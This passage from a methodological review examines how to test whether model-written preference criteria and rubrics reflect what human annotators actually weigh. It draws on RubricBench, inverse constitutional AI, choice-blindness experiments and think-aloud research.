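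Agreement rates may not be comparable if only some studies let annotators declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also reports 63% agreement between people, but with three possible verdicts, so random judges would agree only a third of the time. Without ties, agreement was 81%. The formula for the ceiling assumes two options, so only the 81% figure fits it. That figure gives a ceiling of up to 89%, while 63% would have given 75%. The ceiling also depends on which responses people compare. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), experts compared GPT-4-Turbo's responses with those of two weaker models, and they agreed with each other 79.4% of the time for one model and 89.8% for the other.

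With many votes on each pair, researchers can check how often individuals side with the majority. This can overstate agreement, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Even 15 people tossing coins would side with their own majority about 60% of the time. It is safer to split the annotators at random into two halves and compare the halves' majorities, because neither half's votes affect the other's. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports both checks for synthetic speech. On clips from commercial systems, listeners sided with the majority 76.4% of the time, counting only pairs with a clear majority. When the 15 listeners were split into halves, the halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

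### Results for the two main methods

Findeis and colleagues ran their largest test of reversed labels on the 648 pairs in AlpacaEval, each labeled by four people. They reversed the majority label for each pair, wrote constitutions from half the pairs and tested them on the other half. With a constitution, GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed labels on average, compared with 34% without one.

The judge had clearly learned something about the labels from the constitutions, but perhaps little more than "pick the worse one". If GPT-4o had reversed its usual verdicts, it would have matched about 66% of the labels. Findeis and colleagues included this baseline in a smaller version with 65 test pairs, where it matched 72% of the labels and the constitutions matched 66%. They suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses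 its verdicts even on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, much of the gain is weak evidence about the individual criteria.

The constitutions did not help GPT-4o predict the original labels, which record what people actually preferred. It matched 68% of them with a constitution and 73% without. When it wrote new principles for each pair without seeing human choices, it matched 69%. GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so even a correct constitution could improve its predictions only slightly. Findeis and colleagues say the test is most useful for preferences the judge doesn't share, which makes it less useful for much ordinary preference data.

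The score also depends on which model acts as the judge. GPT-4o matched 70% of the test labels when it used the constitution that did best on the reversed training labels. With the same constitution, Claude 3 Opus matched about 59% and Claude 3 Haiku about 60%.

Findeis and colleagues did not include a length-only rule, but one of their candidate principles, which favours the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", comes close. When GPT-4o-mini applied this principle, it was right on 52% of the relevant pairs in AlpacaEval, 57% in Arena and 58% in PRISM. A list that scored 58% on Arena would therefore do barely better than a preference for length.

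Movva and colleagues use a logistic regression to predict choices from their features, which avoids the problem of the judge's own preferences at this stage. They measure its success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. If we randomly pick one pair that response A won and another that response B won, AUC is the chance that the model gives A a higher probability of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.67 does not mean that the model gets 67% of choices right, so it is not comparable with the accuracies above.

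Averaged over five of the seven datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data reached 0.766. The features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The gap varied widely between datasets. On Arena the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, but on HH-RLHF the scores were 0.587 and 0.789. The missing prompt may partly explain the larger gap, since adding information about how prompt and response relate improved a similar model on HH-RLHF.

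A reward model is a useful benchmark but not a noise ceiling, since a better model might predict more of people's choices. Movva and colleagues found that increasing the reward model's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters barely improved its predictions on their largest dataset, which suggests that they were near the limit for models of that type.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) used people's ratings in the first turn of each conversation to estimate weights for features such as length and relevance, then tested whether the weights predicted the same people's later choices. They predicted 54.8% of 17,908 choices correctly, which is clearly better than chance (standard error 0.4 points), but not by much. Both responses in each later pair came from the same model, so the two were probably often similar. Length had the strongest association with people's ratings, although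 the survey of participants' priorities had not mentioned it.

### When the wrong criterion predicts well

A list can beat every baseline except the reward model and still name the wrong quality. Suppose that annotators choose the longer response 90% of the time and ignore how informative it is. Longer responses usually contain more information, so out of 100 pairs, the longer response is also the more informative one in 80. In the other 20, the shorter response is more informative. A judge with a rubric that names only informativeness would do as follows:

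| Rubric | Matches in the 80 pairs where the cues agree | Matches in the 20 pairs where they conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is longer" | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| "Is more informative" | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The second rubric matches 74 choices even though informativeness influenced none of them. Where the cues agree, the more informative response is also the longer one, which annotators tend to prefer. The rubric does worse than the length rubric only where the cues conflict, and there are too few of those pairs to lower its total much. If the cues agreed in 95 pairs instead of 80, the informativeness rubric would match 86 choices, and the length rubric would still match 90.

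Suppose a second group of annotators ignores length and chooses the more informative response 74% of the time. The informativeness rubric again matches 74 of their choices, and this time it correctly describes what they attend to. The total is the same for both groups, but among the 20 conflict pairs the rubric matches about 15 of the second group's choices and only 2 of the first group's.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of ambiguity the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that for many datasets, many different models predict about equally well, and that very simple models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular data with noisy outcomes. If preference data behave similarly, a short list of criteria can predict choices nearly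 as well as a reward model, as on Arena, but other short lists could do the same.

*PReMISE* tested rubrics from six methods on up to 3,000 held-out pairs from each of four datasets and averaged the results over three judges. Accuracies ranged only from about 65% to 69%, though the rubrics had little in common. Inverse Constitutional AI averaged about three criteria and scored 67.5%. AgentEval, which writes criteria from a description of the task and uses no preference data, scored 68.2%. Auto-Rubric scored highest, at 68.7%, with 20 criteria. On the one dataset where *PReMISE* checked how often these criteria applied, fewer than one of them applied to a typical prompt, so the judge must have made many of its choices there on some other basis. The smallest judge was less accurate with *PReMISE*'s own best-predicting rubric than with no rubric.

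Findeis et al. and Movva et al. both acknowledge that their lists may not describe what influenced the annotators. Movva et al. add that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not that feature influenced the annotators. A developer who wants to know what a reward model might learn can therefore use a list that predicts people's choices, even if it is wrong about why they made them.

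### Scoring the pairs where cues conflict

Researchers can partly address this problem by reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which a criterion and the most likely alternative explanation favour different responses. For "is more informative", the obvious alternative is length. Researchers can count the words in each held-out response, have a model rate informativeness without seeing the human choice, and keep the pairs in which the shorter response has the higher rating. If people mostly choose the longer response in these pairs, informativeness explains their choices poorly, even if its overall accuracy is high.

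Measuring accuracy on conflict pairs takes more data than measuring it overall. With 20 conflict pairs, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 400 conflict pairs, or 2,000 pairs in total if one in five is a conflict. Also, if the model tends to rate longer responses as more informative, it will miss many of the conflict pairs.

Length and informativeness are hard to separate even in principle. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), which studied GPT-4 as the judge, divides quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. On this account, a preference for longer responses can partly be a preference for the information they add. A longer response that contains less information than the shorter one is also likely to be repetitive or off-topic,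 so an annotator who rejects it may be reacting to that rather than to the missing information. Experiments that vary each attribute at random handle this better because they don't rely on finding such unusual pairs in existing data.

A regression that includes both cues uses the same information without discarding the other pairs, and it can also compare whole lists. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues put ten features from their own method and ten from Inverse Constitutional AI into one regression that controlled for length. Across the datasets, 34 of the 50 features from their method and 21 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, so each list added some predictive information that the other lacked. But a regression can adjust only for cues that someone has thought to include, and conflict pairs have the same limitation. If annotators were responding to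 a confident tone, and longer responses had that tone more often, length would predict their choices better than informativeness even though length wasn't the reason for them.

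## Comparing model-written rubrics with rubrics written by people

A prediction test covers only the criteria on the list, so its result depends on who wrote the list. Researchers can also ask people to write rubrics for the same prompts and check how far the model's criteria overlap with theirs. This takes more work than a prediction test because people have to write the rubrics, but it can reveal missing criteria even when the model's list predicts people's judgments accurately.

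### Matching the items

The people write their rubrics without seeing the model's, since otherwise they might simply approve its items. A matcher, usually another language model, then decides which items on the two lists mean the same thing. Three numbers summarise the result:

recall = human items with a match / all human items

unmatched share = model items without a match / all model items

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), where precision = 1 − unmatched share.

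Suppose people write 5 items and a model writes 10. Four of the model's items have a match, but two of them repeat each other, so they cover only 3 human items. Recall is 3/5, or 60%. The other 6 of the model's 10 items are unmatched, so precision is 40%. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.48. It stays close to the lower of the two. If the model wrote 100 items and only 5 had a match, each with a different human item, recall would be perfect but F1 would be only about 0.10.

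Researchers often call the share of model-written criteria with no match in the human list the "hallucination rate". That name is accurate only if the human list is complete, and people may also use criteria that are missing from it.

F1 scores also depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 105 questions from HealthBench. For the same rubrics, F1 was around 0.5 when a language model rated the similarity of items from 0 to 9, but as low as 0.1 when two items matched only if one logically implied the other. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same matching rule.

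### The gap on RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues drew the 1,147 pairs in RubricBench from existing preference datasets, choosing only pairs that met at least one of three conditions. The first was that the prompt had several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, someone who wants blockchain explained to their grandparents needs an answer without jargon. The second was that the rejected response might look better than the preferred one because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. The third was that the written reasoning of judge models contained at least two distinct fallacies.

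Two experts then independently wrote yes-or-no items for each instruction. A senior reviewer merged their drafts, keeping the criteria the experts agreed on and dropping any that seemed subjective or inessential. Most final rubrics had four to six items.

The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge picked the response labelled as preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
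|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of these judges did worse than chance, probably because so many of the rejected responses looked better. Writing their own rubrics helped all four, but the experts' rubrics helped far more. Generating extra rubrics did not bring the judges up to the level they reached with the experts' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two random items from the experts' rubric, compared with about 58% when it wrote its own.

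The model-written and expert lists had little in common. Across five methods for generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the unmatched share from 54% to 76%. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria chosen by people, had the highest recall. RocketEval had the lowest unmatched share, but it produced only about four items per prompt and missed nearly two thirds of the experts' items.

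Zhang and colleagues counted two items as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Their matching model agreed with human experts on 79% of 200 sampled items. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because if about 70% of those items had no match, a model that always answered "no match" would have agreed with the experts about 70% of the time.

A weak judge could also produce a gap like this, so Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs. These judges picked the preferred response 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics from Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, the same switch in rubrics lowered its accuracy from 83% to 54%. Both drops are about 30 points, so the gap comes mainly from the generated rubrics rather than the judge. But the study had no condition without a rubric, so we can't tell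 how much the experts' rubrics helped people and how much the generated ones misled them.

Some generated rubrics reversed the experts' verdict. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wanted it "to handle all the cases". The experts considered this unrealistic, so their rubric required a response to say so, define the cases it would cover and write code for those. The model's rubric required the code to handle every case, and to use a code library and a design pattern that the user had never mentioned. It favoured a response that claimed to handle everything but was only a partial converter, while the experts' rubric favoured one that stated its limits and worked within them.

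### Experts' standards and annotators' choices

RubricBench is good evidence that these models' rubrics are poor substitutes for experts' rubrics, but weaker evidence that the models misdescribe what annotators attend to. The experts recorded what should count in a judgment, which may differ from what annotators actually consider.

The experts' rubrics fit the labels well, so they may partly describe the choices too. But the way the pairs were selected makes this fit hard to generalise. For example, suppose one response is at least one and a half times as long as the other in each of 1,000 pairs, and annotators prefer the longer one in 600. The filter for misleading length keeps the 400 pairs in which they preferred the shorter one, and the other 600 are included only if they meet another condition. "Is longer" never predicts the choice in those 400 pairs, although it predicts 60% of the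 choices in the full set. A rubric that ignored length would look right on the filtered pairs but miss something that influenced annotators.

Some labels in RubricBench may not reflect anyone's preference. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the benchmark down by source and lists pairs from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. In those pairs, the "preferred" response may be the one with the correct answer.

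An unmatched item can also correctly describe what annotators attend to. The experts had to leave out anything that depended on the responses, such as one being shorter or better organised than the other. On Arena, where responses with headings and lists win more often, "uses headings and lists" could correctly describe what voters attend to and still count as unmatched.

Zhang and colleagues also had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary individual items were to the user's request. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the model-written items and 10.1% of the experts' items. Since well over half of the model-written items had no match, most of the unmatched ones were probably at least loosely connected to the request. But a model made these ratings, and it may be lenient towards the kind of items that models write.

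People can also fail to foresee their own criteria. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) cites work by Shankar and colleagues (2024) in which people's criteria often emerged only as they worked with model outputs, a phenomenon called "criteria drift". The Arena visitor could have written "gives three statements" and "is concise" before seeing any response, but she probably wouldn't have thought of "does not claim that cars store large amounts of data".

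Judges sometimes add their own criteria, even when they are given an expert rubric. In one RubricBench pair about hydration, both responses passed every item in the rubric, and the judge chose one because it fitted better with "healthy hydration practices".

### Equal accuracy with different criteria

Sun and colleagues nearly closed the accuracy gap on RubricBench. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, their criteria reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for the experts' rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics that the judge wrote itself. They showed a language model labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and had it propose criteria that the preferred response met better than the rejected one. This produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network learned to select relevant ones from the prompt alone, and the system then compared two responses with a weighted sum:

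F(A, B) = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + …

For each criterion, z is positive if response A is better on it and negative if B is, w is the criterion's general weight, and α is its relevance to the prompt. If F is positive, the system picks A. Over three rounds of training, the system looked for pairs it still got wrong or barely got right, and wrote new criteria for them. It also had a model write plausible but inferior responses, to find flaws that the existing criteria missed.

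The weights mattered a great deal. When Sun and colleagues kept the same selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%.

The learned criteria were about as accurate as the experts' rubrics, but on different pairs:

| | Experts' rubric right | Experts' rubric wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned criteria right | 798 pairs | 152 pairs |
| Learned criteria wrong | 155 pairs | 42 pairs |

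The learned criteria and the experts' criteria disagreed on 307 pairs, or 26.8%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 28%. So the learned criteria did not reach the experts' accuracy by reproducing the experts' reasons.

In one of these pairs, the user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later, and the preferred response was a short reply. The experts' rubric rewarded completeness and ranked a longer email, which raised topics the user had not mentioned, above the short reply. The learned criteria penalised the extra material and ranked the short reply higher. In another pair, a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction. The learned criteria ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the rewritten text because the bank, unlike the experts' rubric, had no criterion for whether a response had done the task.

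It is also odd that the system, which normally uses six criteria per prompt, scored 81.5% with only one. Its accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of whether the other five describe what annotators attend to. The single criterion may have done so well partly because of how the pairs were selected. A criterion against unrequested material would do well wherever the rejected response was much longer, and testing a rule that always picks the shorter response would be a useful check on this.

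Models can also write rubrics closer to those of experts when they see examples of experts' rubrics. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench questions, with and without physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions as examples. Without examples, 56% of the physicians' items and 56% of the generated items had no sufficiently similar counterpart. With examples, both figures fell to between 41% and 42%. These figures depend on the similarity threshold, which was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.1, the share of generated items without a counterpart was 9% without examples and 3% with them.

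One of the questions came from a woman in labour at a small rural health post, who asked what to do if there were complications. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but general items, such as recommending immediate transfer to a better-equipped facility. The physicians' rubric also covered working with the staff at the post to arrange transport, and penalised advice that she could not carry out on herself. The examples made the model's items more specific but also more repetitive. For example, one item rewarded advice to transfer and another penalised its absence.

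Rubrics can be similar in wording but differ in substance. When Dhole and Agichtein trained the model directly on physicians' rubrics, its items shared more words with the physicians' items than before. But F1 on the similarity ratings, which were meant to capture meaning, fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

Models can also learn to write better rubrics without expert examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, rewarded a model for writing rubrics that led to good answers, as judged by other generated rubrics for the same prompt. They then used generated and expert rubrics to rank the same eight responses to each of 700 prompts in medicine, finance, law and research. Training raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.16 to 0.46 for their 14-billion-parameter model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation for GPT-5.2 was 0.43. The improvement from training is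 large, but the generated and expert rankings still differ considerably.

### Comparing what the rubrics reward

Two items can look different but reward the same change to a response, or look alike but reward different ones. Skalnes and colleagues therefore compared rubrics by editing responses. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each of their 105 HealthBench questions and then revised its answer to meet every item on a generated rubric, with as few changes as possible. They measured how far this improved the answer by the physicians' standards:

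transfer = net gain in physicians' items passed / physicians' items failed at first.

If an answer fails 10 of the physicians' items, and the revision passes two of those but fails one that the original answer passed, transfer is (2 − 1)/10, or 10%.

Transfer was 11% with rubrics from Opus 5 and not clearly above zero with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But when GPT-5.6-Terra revised its answers to fail every generated item, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' items that they had passed before. These figures may overstate the overlap between the rubrics, because an answer that fails a whole rubric has probably become worse in general.

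Changing an answer's result on one generated item at a time shows the overlap more clearly. Making an answer fail a generated item it had passed caused it to fail at least one of the physicians' items in roughly half of cases. Making an answer pass a generated item it had failed fixed any of the physicians' items in only 13% to 18% of cases. The generated items and the physicians' items seem to overlap on many of the basics that a good answer already covers, but much less on what it still lacks. A generated rubric may therefore detect when an answer gets worse but be a poor guide to improving it.

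### Agreement between rubric writers

Model-written criteria match human ones more often when the criteria are broad. In an approach they call GER-Eval, Siro and colleagues had five models write criteria for four whole datasets instead of single prompts, with and without examples. In about half of the 40 combinations, at least 80% of a model's distinct criteria matched a human one. But agreeing that summaries should be coherent is easier than agreeing on what a particular summary must include.

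The models also gave different scores when they applied the same criteria. Siro and colleagues had several models apply criteria from GPT-4o or Llama, and measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common. For casual dialogue, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 depending on the criterion. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was below 0.2 for every criterion, including relevance and clarity. Two judges may therefore apply criteria differently even when the wording matches.

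People who write rubrics independently will also differ, so the fairest target for a model is the level of agreement between people. RubricBench began with two experts' drafts of each rubric, so Zhang and colleagues had the data to measure this agreement. They instead report agreement on the matching step, which was 85% between two matching models and 79% between a model and people.

Experts can agree on whether a report contains a certain figure and still disagree about whether the rubric should require it. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, but they were applying existing rubrics made up of objective checks, such as whether a calculated value was within a set tolerance.

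HealthBench contains some indirect evidence that experts' standards vary. Skalnes and colleagues found that its rubrics scored physicians' own answers above deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time, although a capable model wrote the "poor" answers, so some may have been fairly good. The rubric for the woman in labour also nearly contradicts itself. One item adds points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour, while another deducts points for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

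Merging experts' drafts hides this variation and sets a stricter standard for models. Suppose two experts each write six items, four of them shared, and a reviewer keeps only those four. Each expert's draft would have an unmatched share of 33% and an F1 of 0.8 against the merged rubric, while the two drafts would have an F1 of about 0.67 against each other. A model that wrote one of the discarded items would get no credit for it, even though an expert had considered it important.

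A fairer test would have at least two people each write a rubric for every prompt, then use the same matching rule to compare their rubrics with each other and the model's rubric with each of theirs. A model with a recall of 54% is close to human performance if two people cover 60% of each other's items, but far behind if they cover 90%. Matching the model's items against a rubric for a different prompt would show how many matches occur by chance.

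Researchers who want to learn about annotators in particular should recruit rubric writers from the same population, since specialists may have different priorities. They should also keep the model's unmatched items for further testing, because some may describe people's choices better than the items everyone thought to write down.

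## Asking people for their reasons during and after the choice

Researchers can ask annotators why they chose one response over another, or record what they say while they decide. Unlike a rubric written in advance, these reasons are about actual choices. If annotators mention a criterion without prompting, that is evidence that they attend to it. The strength of this evidence depends on how well people know what influenced them, which psychologists have disputed since the 1970s.

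### What people can report

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

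Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general theories about what would plausibly cause them. In another study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted almost exactly the same effect.

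Language models learn from people's writing, so they probably reproduce many of the same theories. An annotator may say that she chose a response for its accuracy because she believes that accuracy matters, and GPT-4o may give the same reason because that belief is common in its training data. The two explanations would match even if she had been reacting to the formatting.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons accurately when an influence is noticeable and is a plausible cause of the choice. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They asked their questions after the choice, and they accepted that people might report their reasons more accurately if interrupted while choosing.

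In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people can report whatever they are attending to at the time, and some of it shortly afterwards, while they still remember it. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review had waited too long to ask, or had asked questions that people could answer without consulting their memory. Some had even asked people why they behaved differently from another group, a comparison they had never considered. Reports made during a task were much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, although a sorting rule is easier to put into words than a preference between two essays.

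The two positions have a lot in common. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are focusing on and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, and Ericsson and Simon pointed out that this is the very information their own model says people can report. How far to trust an annotator therefore depends largely on the question:

| Request to the annotator | What it asks for | How far to trust the answer |
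|---|---|---|
| "Say whatever goes through your mind", during the choice | Her current thoughts | Good evidence of what she considered, though incomplete |
| "What do you remember thinking?", straight afterwards | Her memory of those thoughts | Weaker, because she may forget thoughts or fill in gaps |
| "Why did you pick this one?", afterwards | The cause of her choice | May mix memories with her ideas about what makes a good answer |
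| "Would you have picked it without the bullet points?" | What would have happened in a situation she never faced | Weakest, because she can only infer the answer |

A think-aloud protocol can show that an annotator considered a criterion, but not that the criterion affected her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stockings study, draws a related distinction between a decision process and its causes, and argues that researchers who cite the study as evidence against introspection have confused the two. If so, the shoppers could have missed the effect of position and still described their deliberation correctly.

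### Choice blindness

Researchers can test people's explanations by asking them to explain a choice they did not make. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness*. A sincere explanation that does not describe the cause of a choice is a *confabulation*.

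*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After each of ten choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of the ten pages, the response shown was the one the worker had rejected. Workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none.

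Wu sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| Justification | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the response the worker really chose | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Describes the swapped-in response | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
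| Too vague to trace to either response | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications that describe the swapped-in response are the clearest confabulations. For example, one worker was judging answers to why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The worker chose a response about the planet Venus, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet. Such confabulations occurred in 21% of the swaps, far less than the 91% that workers failed to notice. In the 69 cases where workers described the response they had really chosen, they evidently remembered something about it, but that may not have been why they chose it. The vague justifications could apply to either response, so they provide no information about the choice.

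Several features of the study could have made the swaps easy to miss. The justification page showed one response without its letter, and the workers could not compare the two side by side. They may also have had weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. Some probably suspected a swap and said nothing. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who described it in the final questionnaire but had not objected to any swap. Language models did most of the coding, though Wu also had the classifications of content checked by hand.

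Wu concludes that choice blindness threatens the data developers use for training. But the experiment is better evidence about explanations than about votes, because the workers had already voted before the swap. If a worker later justified the wrong response, that would not affect a developer who keeps only the votes, but it would mislead a researcher who treats the justification as the worker's reason.

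Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping both responses on the screen and asking for a specific reason immediately after each choice. They can't screen out confabulations by length or writing time, because in Wu's study, participants who didn't notice that their choice had been swapped wrote justifications similar to genuine ones on both measures. Researchers can more usefully show the two responses and the explanation to a coder who doesn't know the vote, and have the coder guess which response was chosen. If coders guess correctly only slightly more than half the time, the explanations contain too little information to test any criterion.

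### Matching criteria to written explanations

Some preference datasets already include written reasons. Movva and colleagues compared their features with the explanations in part of the Community Alignment dataset. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive ones. A language model judged the matches, and the method that found the features had not used the explanations.

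With four features to choose from, an explanation has four chances to match. If the chances are independent and each feature matches with probability q, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − q)⁴.

A rate of 60.4% then implies that q is about 21%, and a rate of 33.3% implies about 10%. An active feature is therefore about twice as likely as an inactive one to match an explanation, but most active features still don't match.

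The comparison with inactive features rules out some uninteresting reasons for a match, because a lenient matching model or feature names vague enough to fit almost any explanation would raise both rates. The gap between the rates indicates that annotators' explanations refer to real differences between the two responses.

The comparison can't show whether those differences influenced the choice. Suppose response A has headings and concrete steps, and response B has neither. An annotator picks A for its headings but writes that it "gave clear steps". "Gives concrete steps" is an active feature, so her explanation matches it, even though the steps played no part in her choice. Checking her explanation against inactive features can't reveal this mistake, because the responses don't differ on those features.

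A tougher baseline would come from people who have not judged the pair. Researchers could tell them which response won, ask them to guess why, and compare their guesses with the same features. If the guesses also match 60% of the time, the annotators' explanations give no evidence that they know more about their own choices than other people could guess. Researchers could also check whether annotators more often mention active features that predict votes than active features that don't. If they do, that would be somewhat better evidence that the explanations reflect what influenced their choices.

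Explanations that match no active feature are also worth reading. Some will be too brief to match anything, but others may name a criterion the method missed or correct a misleading one. For example, if annotators who rejected responses about sustainability complain that the advice was irrelevant, the criterion should be "stays on topic".

Every feature matched at least 32 of the 5,000 explanations, and the most common matched 866. Using these counts as weights would be a mistake, since people may mention a quality often because it is easy to put into words. Finding out whether people can accurately state how much each quality matters to them requires a separate test that compares their stated priorities with their choices.

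### A think-aloud procedure for preference pairs

Recording people's thoughts as they judge avoids some of the problems with explanations written afterwards. The instructions should ask annotators to say whatever goes through their mind as they read and decide, but not to give reasons, since Ericsson and Simon's model implies that people asked to explain themselves will produce thoughts they would not otherwise have had. The instructions should also not mention any criteria, because an annotator who hears "consider accuracy and clarity" will probably talk about those.

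Annotators then practise on a few pairs that are not part of the study. Practice on the task itself seems to help. In a randomised trial, *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* found that golfers considered training clearer when it included examples from golf. With preference pairs, annotators can pick up a criterion from an example, so a demonstration should use a different kind of choice, such as one between two train tickets.

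When an annotator falls silent, the researcher gives a neutral reminder. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, used "Please tell me what you are thinking" and needed it only about once every 50 trials. A question such as "What do you think of the formatting?" would defeat the purpose of the study by directing the annotator's attention to formatting. Annotators will be silent for longer here than in most tasks because they have a lot to read. Some will read the responses aloud, and those parts of the recording won't show what they think of the text.

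Health researchers have used the think-aloud method with *discrete choice experiments*, in which people choose between options described by a few attributes. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice and Best Worst Scaling Methods*, interviews lasted 38 minutes on average, and only one participant needed prompting to keep talking. The transcripts contained strong evidence that people compared the options and traded one attribute against another. This is encouraging for studying how people judge AI responses, although a short table of attributes is much easier to discuss than two long responses.

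When participants talk about their choices, they can also reveal considerations that the researchers left out. *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients* asked people in the Netherlands who should have surgery first when hospitals lack capacity. Their choices reflected emotional, ethical and social considerations as well as the attributes in the task. A study of model-written criteria needs to let participants give such reasons, or it will miss criteria that the model didn't write.

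### Whether talking changes the judgment

Thinking aloud might change the process it is meant to record. Russo and colleagues had 24 students do four kinds of task, sometimes thinking aloud and sometimes in silence. Talking had no reliable effect on accuracy in anagrams or visual puzzles. It lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three-digit numbers in their heads, presumably because they had to talk and remember partial sums at the same time. When students chose which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff, talking raised accuracy by 20 points.

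The gambles are the closest of the four tasks to a preference pair, and Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that talking would not affect accuracy on them. If talking made the students more careful, it could do the same to annotators, who might check aloud a claim they would otherwise skim. "Is accurate" would then come up more in the transcripts than it does in ordinary annotation.

Most of the evidence, however, suggests that thinking aloud has little effect on how people behave. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) that found no evidence that prompting people to think aloud changes their behaviour. In the paper's own study, 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and 60 others played without being asked to talk. Those who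 thought aloud took 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for the others, and solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53%. The difference in the share solved fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups found the same problems hard.

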